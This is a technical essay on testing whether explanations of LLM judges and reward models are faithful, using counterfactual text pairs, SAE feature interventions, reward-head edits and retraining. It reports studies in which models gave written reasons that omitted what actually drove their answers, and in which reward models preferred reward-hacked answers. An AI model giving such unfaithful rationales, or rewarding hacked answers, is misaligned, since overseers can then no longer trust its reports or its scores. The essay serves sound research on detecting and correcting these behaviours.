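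When a judge chooses between two responses, an edit that raises the probability of the first by δ lowers that of the second by δ, so the effect is (δ, −δ). Cosine distance is then 0 if the explanation gets the sign of the effect right and 2 if it gets it wrong. The difference in norms is √2 times the error in the absolute size of the effect.

The main experiment tested six explanation methods on BERT, a small language model trained to predict star ratings. A simple baseline did best overall. It estimates the effect of bad food by finding another review with bad food and the same predicted labels for service, ambiance and noise, then subtracting the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two methods matched it on any distance. One of them, S-Learner, uses logistic regression to predict the model's output from the concept labels, much as Calderon and colleagues do for judges. The result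 is mildly encouraging for their approach, but rating a restaurant review with four clearly defined concepts is much easier to explain than choosing between two answers with hundreds of candidate concepts.

### How LIBERTy generates its pairs

A person who edits a text decides what else to change along with the concept. For example, an editor asked to make a nurse older in an interview may change the age but not the years of experience, although older nurses usually have more experience. Comparing the original and edited interviews then measures the effect of that edit, which may differ from the effect of age in the process that produced the interviews.

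Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by writing down the process first. Their structural causal model is a set of equations that determine each concept from the concepts that influence it and some random noise. In the dataset of interviews with nurses, age A and tenure T (years in nursing) each have three levels, 0 to 2, and

T = min(2, max(0, round(0.8A + ε))),

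where ε is the noise for that nurse. Once the equations have set all the concepts, GPT-4o writes the interview. It also receives a persona (a few facts about the nurse) and a template for the conversation, which make the texts more varied and realistic.

To generate the second text of a pair, the researchers set one concept to a new value and recalculate every concept that depends on it. They keep the noise, persona and template the same and have GPT-4o write the text again. For a nurse in the youngest group with noise ε = 0.1, tenure is round(0.1) = 0, which means 4 to 9 years. Moving her to the oldest group gives round(1.7) = 2, which means 20 to 25 years, so the new interview describes an older nurse with more experience.

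The three datasets contain 3,247 such pairs. Models predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, which of three diseases a patient has, or how well qualified a job applicant is. Each dataset has at least eight concepts. None of the tasks involves judging another model's responses.

This improves on edited reviews mainly because the intervention that produced the second text and its expected consequences are explicit. It also avoids the cost of human editors. But GPT-4o writes the texts, so if it writes more confidently about older nurses, that change counts as an effect of age. The researchers run GPT-4o at temperature 0 so that, in principle, the two texts differ only because of the intervention. Human annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts and rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as two versions of the same text.

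The pairs measure total effects, whereas RATE and a regression that includes every concept tend to give direct effects. If a judge rewards depth only because deeper answers are more complete, such a regression could correctly give depth a weight of zero and still differ from a LIBERTy-style reference.

### Which explanation methods came closest

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. Three were small models trained on each dataset, and the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, were only prompted. Most of the methods use matching, as the CEBaB baseline does. They find the three most similar texts that already have the new concept value and compare the model's outputs. They differ in how they measure similarity.

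The next table gives the results for single texts. Error is the average of the three CEBaB distances, so lower is better. Order agreement is calculated for each output class and then averaged.

| Method | Error, all models | Order, all models | Error, GPT-4o | Order, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match using an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Match on similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
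| Match on identical predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Match using sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Match using a general encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Have an LLM rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's activations | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | – |

The researchers tried erasure only on the disease data and not on GPT-4o, so its averages are not strictly comparable with the others.

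The best method matches texts using DeBERTa, a small language model, trained to predict the same labels as the models under study. One of those models is also a DeBERTa trained on this task, and the method's order agreement for it is 0.88. Much of the method's lead may come from this similarity. For GPT-4o, which is closer to an LLM judge, the method's order agreement is only 0.02 higher than the next best method's.

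LLM rewrites give the right order of effects about half the time, about as often as guessing would. This is surprising because Gat and colleagues found that they were the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that LLMs and people edit texts in similar ways, so an LLM can score well on a benchmark of human edits by imitating those edits. On LIBERTy, the LLM would have to guess how changing one concept affects the others.

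The choice of prompt also mattered. The researchers used a prompt that fixes the concepts that influence the target but allows changes in those the target influences. They describe this prompt as the best of four, but in their published comparison on the job-applicant data, a prompt that fixes all the other concepts had a higher average order agreement (0.58 compared with 0.54). The main results may therefore slightly understate what rewriting can do. They mean that agreement with human edits is weak evidence that a rewrite captures a total effect, but they don't show that RATE's rewrites are wrong, since RATE does not ask the LLM to guess downstream effects.

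The rankings over whole datasets include a real case like the invented one above. For Qwen-2.5 on the interviews with nurses, the three concepts with the largest measured effects were gender, department and age. The researchers list the top three concepts from three methods: the best matching method, LLM rewriting, and ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for the predictions among concepts. All three methods ranked gender first, but none had department in its top three.

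A faithful explanation also has to describe the model accurately, even when the model differs from the process that generated the data. In the job-applicant data, GPT-4o was less sensitive to age than the equations imply (0.355 compared with 0.913). According to the researchers, safety training explains its generally low sensitivity to demographic concepts. But in the interviews with nurses, it was more sensitive to race than the equations imply (0.724 compared with 0.484), so safety training does not reduce every demographic effect.

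### Comparing stated reasons with measured influences

Researchers can also score a model's own written explanation against measured effects. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5 choosing between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

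They define the causal effect of concept C on the answer to question x as

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL(P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of the model's explanations that present C as an influence, averaged over the original and edited questions. Faithfulness F(x) is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question.

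To estimate these quantities, GPT-4o lists the concepts and edits the question to change or remove each one. The model under study then answers each version 50 times. A direct estimate of CE from so few answers would be noisy, so Matton and colleagues fit a Bayesian hierarchical model. It assumes that concepts of the same category have effects of similar size, so data on each concept help estimate the effects of the others. They use a second hierarchical model to estimate the correlation between CE and EE. They rescale both to have the same standard deviation within each question, so the slope from regressing EE on CE equals their correlation, and use data from all the questions to estimate each question's slope.

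The table gives the estimates for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to conclude that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful, but the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had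 asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the cautious answer, but the explanations gave the question's ambiguity as the reason.

On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The prompts in both experiments asked for step-by-step reasoning, but this did not prevent these omissions.

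The correlation has some weaknesses. It is imprecise for the bake-sale question, which has only three concepts. A direct calculation gives GPT-4o a correlation of −0.50, while the hierarchical model gives −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Adding irrelevant concepts can also improve the score. If two concepts have effects of 0.3 and 0.5 and appear in 100% and 10% of explanations, their correlation is −1. Adding three concepts that have no effect and never appear raises it to 0.43, although the explanations are no better. KL divergence also has no sign, so the score doesn't penalize an explanation that correctly identifies an influence but gets its direction wrong.

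Changing one concept at a time can also hide the effects of correlated concepts. If two symptoms each point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though removing both would change it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### What this implies for a judge's rationale

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, not judging tasks, but a judge's rationale is the same kind of explanation. A judge that writes "response A shows greater depth" may have chosen A for its length or formatting. To test the rationale, a researcher could change depth, length and formatting separately, have the judge assess each version many times, and compare how much each change affects the verdict with how often the rationales cite that property. Without such a test, the rationale is better treated as a source of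 concepts to test than as evidence of why the judge decided as it did.

Studies of LLM judges have tested a narrower case, in which a response carries a label that should be irrelevant. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), two judges consistently favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950), and responses labelled as human-written over those labelled as LLM-written. None of the written justifications mentioned the labels. However, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that a judge acknowledged favouring answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not mention its bias towards answers presented as refined versions.

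*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses two measures for such tests. The verdict shift rate is the share of comparisons in which swapping the labels changes the choice, and the cue acknowledgment rate is how often the rationale mentions the label. The paper describes a perfectly faithful judge as one with a low shift rate and, where relevant, a moderate or high acknowledgment rate. This description combines being unbiased with being faithful. If a judge's choices often follow the labels and its rationales acknowledge this, the judge is biased but its rationales are faithful. If the labels don't affect its choices, its rationales need not mention them, and a rationale that cited them as reasons would be unsound. Testing faithfulness therefore requires comparing the two rates.

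A similar problem affects cue invariance, which *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes as a practical substitute for faithfulness. A judge that ranks summaries is cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant label affects neither its ranking nor measurable properties of its rationale. This is a useful check for the influence of irrelevant labels, but a judge unaffected by them could still produce a rationale that cites accuracy when its ranking depends on length.

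### Graphs for concepts that influence one another

A causal graph can show that depth affects the verdict by making an answer more complete (depth → completeness → verdict), but a list of weights cannot. The graph predicts that adding depth will change the verdict if completeness can change too, but not if completeness stays fixed.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues build such graphs for three tasks, including the choice between two Reddit answers. For this judging task, the method works as follows:

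1. The judge chooses between the two answers.
2. The same LLM proposes concepts that distinguish the cases where it chose the first answer from those where it chose the second, and the method keeps at most five. For each pair, the LLM marks whether each concept supports the first answer, the second, both or neither.
3. The LLM rewrites the text to change one concept at a time. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, forming a chain that covers combinations of concepts missing from the original data.
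4. An algorithm called σ-CG infers the arrows from which variables remain associated after accounting for others.

Most algorithms of this kind assume that influence never runs in a circle. σ-CG allows cycles, so a graph can show clarity and completeness each affecting how the other is perceived. Because concepts can be related, the editing step also accepts rewrites that change one or two concepts besides the target. With five concepts, however, two is half of the remaining four, so some rewrites are far from isolated interventions.

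The researchers build a separate graph for each question because the reasons for preferring an answer about food have little to do with the reasons for preferring one about programming. Each graph starts from a single pair of answers. The LLM generates varied versions of that pair with few restrictions before the checked chain of rewrites begins. Reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict in over 30% of cases, so the researchers run one chain for each order. This balances the position bias in the data, but the graph does not include position as a concept.

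### Testing the graphs by prediction

No correct graph is known, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test whether the verdict's parents, the concepts with arrows pointing directly to it, predict it better than other combinations of concepts do. If the graph is right, concepts that act only through the parents should add little to the prediction once the parents are known. The table gives the results for the judging task. By chance, the predicted verdict would be right 50% of the time, and the parents would rank among the three best combinations about 12% of the time.

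| Judge | Graphs | Accuracy using parents | Average accuracy of other combinations | Parents in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 48 | 79% | 74% | 57.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 | 83% | 78% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 64% | 62% | 64.4% |

The parents do better for all three judges, but the comparison may favour them. It leaves out combinations that contain all the parents. If a graph has four parents out of five concepts, 25 of the 29 remaining non-empty combinations are smaller than the parent set. A larger set usually predicts better, whether or not its members are causes. Comparing the parents only with sets of the same size would remove this advantage.

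Accurate predictions also cannot confirm that the arrows point the right way. The researchers require the verdict to have no outgoing arrows, and they assume that the text affects it only through the listed concepts. The LLM may mark clarity and practicality as supporting an answer because it already prefers that answer, as with Gemini's marks for the regressions. The graph would still show arrows from clarity and practicality to the verdict. This is hard to rule out because the same LLM chooses the answer, marks the concepts and produces the rewrites.

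There is also less evidence for the judging graphs than for those of the other two tasks, sentiment analysis and disease diagnosis. Only those two tasks were used to test whether the graph stops changing as the chains grow and whether the extra rewrites improve predictions on new data. On the disease data, which come from LIBERTy, the LLMs also recovered symptoms from the causal model that generated the texts. This suggests that the method can find concepts, but for a judge's preferences there is no known list of concepts to check the results against.

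A direct test of a judging graph would use its arrows to predict the results of new interventions. If the graph contains depth → completeness → verdict, people could write some versions of an answer that add depth without changing completeness, and others that change both. Only the second set should change the judge's choices.

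## Intervening on the judge instead of the response

Any edit to a response may change something besides the intended concept. A tester can avoid this by changing the judge instead, through its internal activations, its instructions or its training data. The response is then the same in both conditions, so extra words or corrected typos cannot explain a difference in the score. But the tester has to show that the altered part of the judge corresponds to the named concept, and that the altered judge's behavior is still evidence about the original judge.

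### Scaling one feature

A reward model converts a response into activations, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through its layers until the last one produces a score. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can break down the activations at one layer into a few active features, much as they do with embeddings. Each feature i has a strength zᵢ and a direction fᵢ, the pattern it adds to the activations. To scale one feature by a factor c and leave the others alone, a tester can replace the activations h with

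h′ = h + (c − 1)zᵢfᵢ

and let the remaining layers finish the scoring. Setting c = 0 suppresses the feature, and c = 5 makes it five times as strong.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, amplified a feature in this way in a reward model trained on about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets. Their SAE has 16,384 features. To find the ones related to safety, they added up each feature's strength over all the preferred responses (Hᵢ⁺) and all the rejected ones (Hᵢ⁻) and calculated

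sᵢ = (Hᵢ⁺ − Hᵢ⁻)/(Hᵢ⁺ + Hᵢ⁻ + C),

where the constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the relevance to safety of the features with the largest positive or negative sᵢ, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating.

The intervention made feature 3389, which GPT-4o had described as refusing harmful activities and discouraging violence and misinformation, five times as strong. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 pairs from ordinary chat. In one safety pair, the preferred response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected response's score stayed the same.

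The first result is causal evidence that the feature affects the score. The chat result is a weaker control than it looks, because multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it inactive. It shows where the feature is active, but not whether amplifying another feature would have raised the safety scores just as much. Shi and colleagues did not test a random feature for comparison. Such a feature would need to be about as active in the same 20 responses, because most of the 16,384 features are inactive in any given text and amplifying them would have no effect.

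A fivefold increase also overstates the feature's normal effect. If the score rises in proportion to the feature's strength, then adding four times the normal strength raised the score by 1.04 points, and the normal strength contributes about 0.26. Later layers may not respond proportionally, so suppressing the feature would measure its normal contribution more directly. Shi and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, which seems right because it covers one feature and 40 pairs.

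### A feature and its name

Amplifying a feature measures its effect on the score but does not test its description, which can be wrong. Feature 1472, which ranked first in the same study, has a contrast score of +0.59, so it is more active in the preferred responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm and discrimination. The feature may respond to any discussion of such content, including refusals. Another feature has a description about avoiding violence and promoting respect, but the paper lists it among those linked to unsafe behaviour.

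A concept explanation holds only if the concept in the text changes the feature and the feature changes the score. Internal interventions test only whether the feature changes the score. Counterfactual rewrites could test whether the concept changes the feature, if the tester recorded the feature's strength before and after each edit.

The second link can also be built into the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, a new reward model that discards the upper half of an LLM and calculates the score directly from SAE features:

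r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ.

Multiplying the weight wᵢ by c changes the score by exactly (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ. When SARM compares two responses, feature i contributes wᵢ(zᵢ(y₁) − zᵢ(y₂)) to the difference in their scores, and these contributions add up to that difference. The explanation is therefore exact as long as it refers to features by number.

Naming the features introduces uncertainty. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations" based on texts that activate it. One of the three published examples is a warning against asking for sensitive information, but another is a routine offer to help with any other questions. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that SARM rewards ethical reasoning, but this feature may partly reward polite closing lines.

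The researchers tested one feature, the one most associated with safety, by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose visibly for good responses to safety prompts but hardly changed for all other responses, including bad responses to the same prompts. They report this only as a plot of the two distributions. Because the formula determines how the new weight changes the score wherever the feature is active, the plot mainly shows which responses activate the feature.

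This study did not scale a random feature either. It did replace the trained encoder, which computes the features, with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and this lowered the overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 73.6 to 68.4. The drop is evidence that the learned features make SARM more accurate, but it does not test what any feature means. SARM also cannot explain an existing judge, because it is a different reward model with its own features and weights.

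### Editing the reward head

A standard reward model also ends with a weighted sum, r = w·h, where h is the final list of activations and the vector w is called the reward head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes w so that the model no longer rewards certain faults. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one "hacked", meaning that it has a fault that a reward model might miss. Some hacked answers cite invented court cases, for example, and others drop caveats such as "likely". In the legal part of the benchmark, the two answers are nearly the same length.

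The method has three steps:

1. Using only the training pairs, find the three or four kinds of fault on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, take the pairs in which the model preferred the hacked answer. Average the difference in activations, hacked minus sound, and rescale it to length 1. This gives a direction v.
3. Subtract from w a multiple α of the part of w that lies along these directions: w′ = w − αPw, where P is the projection onto them.

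In an invented example of the edit, the model has two activations, accuracy and polish. They are (3, 1) for the sound answer and (2, 2) for the hacked one. With w = (1, 2), the model scores the sound answer 5 and the hacked one 6. The hacked answer's activations minus the sound answer's are (−1, 1), and the part of w along that direction is (−0.5, 0.5).

| α | Edited head | Sound answer | Hacked answer |
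|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 6 |
| 1.25 | (1.625, 1.375) | 6.25 | 6 |
| 2.5 | (2.25, 0.75) | 7.5 | 6 |

The edit lowers the weight of polish but also raises the weight of accuracy, because the hacked answer differed in both, so an improvement after such an edit does not show which of the two had caused the model's errors.

The tie at α = 1 is guaranteed, because the edited model's average preference for the hacked answers, over the pairs used to compute the direction, is always (1 − α) times the original. Above α = 1, the preference reverses. The improvement on those pairs would occur whatever they had in common, so the evidence has to come from new pairs.

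The next table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model preferred the sound answer. For comparison, it includes models fine-tuned on the 157 RewardHackBench training pairs mixed with five times as many general preference pairs.

| Reward model | α | Targeted faults, original | Targeted, fine-tuned | Targeted, edited | Other faults, original | Other, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
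| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
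| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

The edit raised the rate for targeted faults by 24 points on average, compared with about 7 for fine-tuning. The paper's text gives 21.1 points and states that the other faults improved for all eight models, but its table shows small declines for three. The gains on new pairs are large, so the directions must capture something that recurs across examples of a fault. This is impressive given that some directions came from only three pairs.

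All eight values of α are above 1, however, so the edited models penalise the directions that the originals rewarded. On a benchmark where the hacked answer is always worse, penalising these directions can score better than ignoring them. RM-Mistral's preference along them is reversed and one and a half times as strong as before. Such a model is useful to someone who wants a better judge, but its results overstate how much of the original model's error came from rewarding these directions. A test at exactly α = 1 would measure that better.

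Results on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, are somewhat reassuring about side effects. On its hard questions, seven of the eight models improved and the other fell by 0.1 points. This check is not fully independent, because the researchers also considered RM-Bench performance when choosing α.

### Which directions to compare with

Liu and colleagues do not report a control edit along random directions. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for a reward model with 4,096 activations. The cosine for the directions from misjudged pairs averages 0.24. Removing a random direction would leave the reward head almost unchanged, so this control would be easy to beat, and beating it would show little about any particular fault.

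The high cosine is partly a result of how the pairs were selected. When the researchers used all the training pairs instead of only the misjudged ones, the cosine averaged −0.05. They take the increase as a sign that the misjudged pairs isolate what the model rewards. But a pair counts as misjudged only if w·(h_hacked − h_sound) is positive, so a direction averaged from such pairs must have a positive cosine with w.

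A closer control would apply the same three steps to an equal number of ordinary mistakes, such as general preference pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. The resulting directions would also have a positive cosine with w. If removing them fixed the invented citations just as well, the original directions would reflect a general tendency to make mistakes rather than anything specific to this fault.

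The nearest existing control is a "style" direction, which the researchers estimated from the difference between long and short answers that were both sound. Removing it changed the rate for targeted faults by −0.8 points on average, with a range of −15.4 to +8.6 across models. Removing the part of each fault direction unrelated to style raised the rate by 5.3 points, and removing the whole fault direction raised it by 16.7. The −0.8 average suggests that a general preference for longer, more elaborate answers did not cause most of these errors.

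Liu and colleagues conclude from the last two figures that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. Ordinary algebra could produce the same pattern. Write the fault direction as v = as + bt, where s is style and t is the rest. If Δ is the difference in activations between two answers, removing v changes the difference in their scores by (w·v)(v·Δ). Multiplying this out gives the separate effects of s and t, scaled by a² and b², plus

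ab[(w·s)(t·Δ) + (w·t)(s·Δ)],

which appears in neither separate removal. The combined effect can therefore exceed the sum of the parts even though the reward head only adds things up.

*BiasReducer* (2026) edits reward heads one attribute at a time. For each attribute, it tries several edit strengths and keeps only those that reduce accuracy on held-out preference data by no more than a set amount. This is a sensible safeguard for a repair, but it does not replace a control direction, because an edit can pass this check and still be unrelated to the attribute it is named after.

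These methods need a reward head, which an LLM judge does not have. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) extends internal interventions to such judges. It reports that a small classifier trained on a judge's activations can recover information about the better answer that the judge's verdict does not reflect. This result is predictive and does not by itself show what the judge uses. The paper also reports changing the activations of 41 judges while they processed a comparison, which located the computation that sets the verdict. It found that biases towards surface properties run through internal pathways that attribution methods, which assign credit for an output to parts of the model, do not reliably identify. This is a reason to confirm attribution results by intervention. The evidence is causal, but it concerns surface biases and does not test a ranked list of concepts such as depth or directness.

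### Telling the judge which concepts to use

Anyone who can prompt a judge can change its instructions, even if its activations are not public. In Tie Break, Calderon and colleagues did this for pairs on which a judge's choice had changed with the order of the responses. They asked the judge to decide again using four named concepts and compared its new choice with the human one. A tie counts as half correct, so guessing would produce no gain.

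The concepts came from four sources: a random draw, the explanation of the judge, the explanation of human preferences, and the difference between those two explanations. If the benefit comes from naming the right concepts, random ones should help least. Concepts from the difference should help most, because they direct the judge to what people care about but it neglects. Calderon and colleagues report gains of up to 10%, rising in this order.

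The order does not hold for GPT-4o-mini, where concepts from the judge's own explanation gained less than random ones (2.2 points compared with 3.5).

That result would count against the explanation of GPT-4o-mini only if telling a judge to use its own concepts should make it agree more with people, and there is little reason to expect that. If GPT-4o-mini already decides by expertise and depth of knowledge, telling it to do so adds nothing, whereas random concepts might make it consider something new. So a correct explanation of a judge could produce no gain in agreement, and a wrong one could produce a large gain if it happened to name things that people like.

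Agreement with people also measures what drives the judge only indirectly. The new prompt gives the judge a different criterion, so the result reflects how well it applies that criterion. Success is also measured against human choices, which may be unrelated to the judge's original decision. If a tester told the length-only judge from the first example to settle its ties by accuracy, and it followed the instruction, its agreement with people would probably rise, even though its original decisions depended only on length. Calderon and colleagues call improvements in such applications "indirect evidence" of faithfulness.

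Tie Break is better evidence about the explanation of human preferences, because it tests whether concepts that supposedly matter to people help predict their choices. But it covers only difficult pairs, and four concepts that describe good answers in general might help just as much.

A tester could use instructions to test an explanation of the judge more directly, by taking pairs on which the judge is consistent and comparing its verdicts with and without the instruction. If the explanation is right, telling the judge to decide by its own top concepts should change fewer verdicts than telling it to decide by random ones. Telling it to ignore a top concept should change more verdicts than telling it to ignore a random one. A judge may still be influenced by length even when its output states that it ignored length, so the tester would have to check that the judge can follow such an instruction,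 for instance with pairs rewritten to differ only in the concept concerned.

### Changing the training data

The third approach is to train a reward model on altered data and see how its preferences differ. Shi and colleagues used their 32 safety features to find the training pairs with the clearest contrast between a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. They reversed the labels of those pairs and trained a new reward model. As controls, they did the same to pairs chosen at random, by their difference in reward, or by scores from GPT-4o-mini. With the original labels, the smaller of their two reward models scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

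| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By difference in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 92.3 | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 500 pairs chosen by the features lowered the safety score by nine points, and reversing ten times as many lowered it by more than 20 points without harming chat performance. Removing pairs had a much smaller effect. Dropping the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety contrast raised the safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 after dropping random pairs.

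The features clearly pick out training examples that teach a reward model about safety. But none of the three controls ranked the pairs by other features. A test specific to these features would compare them with 32 random ones, or with features that separate preferred from rejected responses but that GPT-4o rated irrelevant to safety. Reversing the labels of any set of obvious safety examples should also damage safety, even if the original reward model made little use of these features. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the features relate to safety than that the original model used them to score responses.

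He and colleagues start from an explanation and try to remove the faults it names. They applied their explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, filtered the reasons by intervention and combined them into six suspected biases:

- padding an answer with restatements
- formal or technical polish
- repeating the user's own context
- adding topics the user did not ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

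GPT-4o then rewrote rejected responses from a preference dataset to add one of these behaviours. In one example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". The preferred response stayed the same, and the researchers kept a pair only if that response was still better. They then trained the reward model on these pairs, in which the added behaviour was always in the rejected response. As a control, they trained another copy on an equal amount of general preference data.

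The table gives the results on RewardHackBench and on JudgeBiasBench, a second benchmark of biases.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench, original | General data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench, original | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| Skywork | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

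On RewardHackBench, FsfairX gained 7.6 points from the targeted data, but it also gained 4.6 points from the general data used as a control. The choice of biases therefore accounts for 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. The Skywork difference amounts to four of the 967 test pairs, and the paper reports only one figure per condition, so a second training run could easily reverse it. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data did better than the general data by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral, which is more convincing, and by 0.3 for Skywork.

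The results by type of fault only partly fit the explanation. Several of the six biases concern style, so the targeted data should help most with answers whose polished writing hides an error. In that category, targeted data did slightly worse than general data for FsfairX (78.8 compared with 79.8) and RM-Mistral (75.1 compared with 75.7), and the same for Skywork. The largest improvements over the original models were on answers to the wrong question, where general data produced most of the gain. Targeted data beat general data by about six points on sycophantic answers for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. This category includes answers that drop their caveats or favour the outcome the user wants, which resemble two of the biases, assertive wording and repeating the user's context.

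### Retraining as evidence for an explanation

Even a clear advantage over general data would not establish that the original model had the six biases. A reward model with no bias toward or against polish would also learn to penalise it if trained on comparisons where polished answers lose. On a benchmark where polish hides faults, that penalty would raise the model's score, as values of α above 1 did for the reward head. The penalty may also be undesirable. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against lists, which people also liked, the models' choices about lists moved further from people's.

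Rewriting is another possible cause. GPT-4o had edited the losing responses in the targeted data, and the general data contained no such edits. GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked answers in the legal part of RewardHackBench by editing the sound ones. A reward model that had only learned to give lower scores to responses with signs of rewriting by an OpenAI model could therefore improve on that part without changing how it scores any named bias.

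One control for this would be to add randomly chosen behaviours to the same rejected responses, using the same rewriting model. Biases discovered in another reward model would be a stricter control, since they are also plausible faults. If training against Skywork's biases improved RM-Mistral just as much, the gain would be evidence that the training data are useful, not that the explainer had identified anything particular to RM-Mistral.

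The most direct evidence would be the effect of each behaviour on reward before and after retraining. A tester would add the behaviour to new responses and record the average change in reward. If the explanation is right, the addition raises the original model's rewards on average, and retraining against that behaviour reduces the increase more than retraining against a different one does. The measurement before retraining already tests the explanation of the original model. Retraining also tests whether someone can use the explanation to repair the model.

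### How a false explanation could pass

The length-only judge shows how each kind of intervention could mislead. Suppose that long answers in the available data are usually deep, and that an explanation claims this judge rewards depth.

| What the tester changes | Result that seems to support "depth" | Check that would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that an LLM has named "depth" | Amplifying it raises the score, because it really tracks length | Add depth to the text at a fixed length: the feature does not change |
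| The instructions | Told to settle ties by depth, the judge agrees with people more often | On consistent pairs, telling it to ignore depth changes no more verdicts than a random concept does |
| The training data | After training on long, deep-looking answers that lose, it is harder to fool with padding | Measure the effect of depth before retraining: it was already zero |

Testers check each intervention by comparing the altered judge with the original or by going back to editing text. The interventions differ in how much they change the judge. Suppressing an internal feature leaves the prompt and the other weights unchanged, so it can show how much a particular verdict depended on that feature, but only if the tester can access the judge's activations. Changing the instructions works on almost any LLM judge, but it replaces the criterion that the explanation was supposed to describe.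 Retraining produces a new judge, so its success is evidence about the old judge only if the tester also measured what the old one rewarded.
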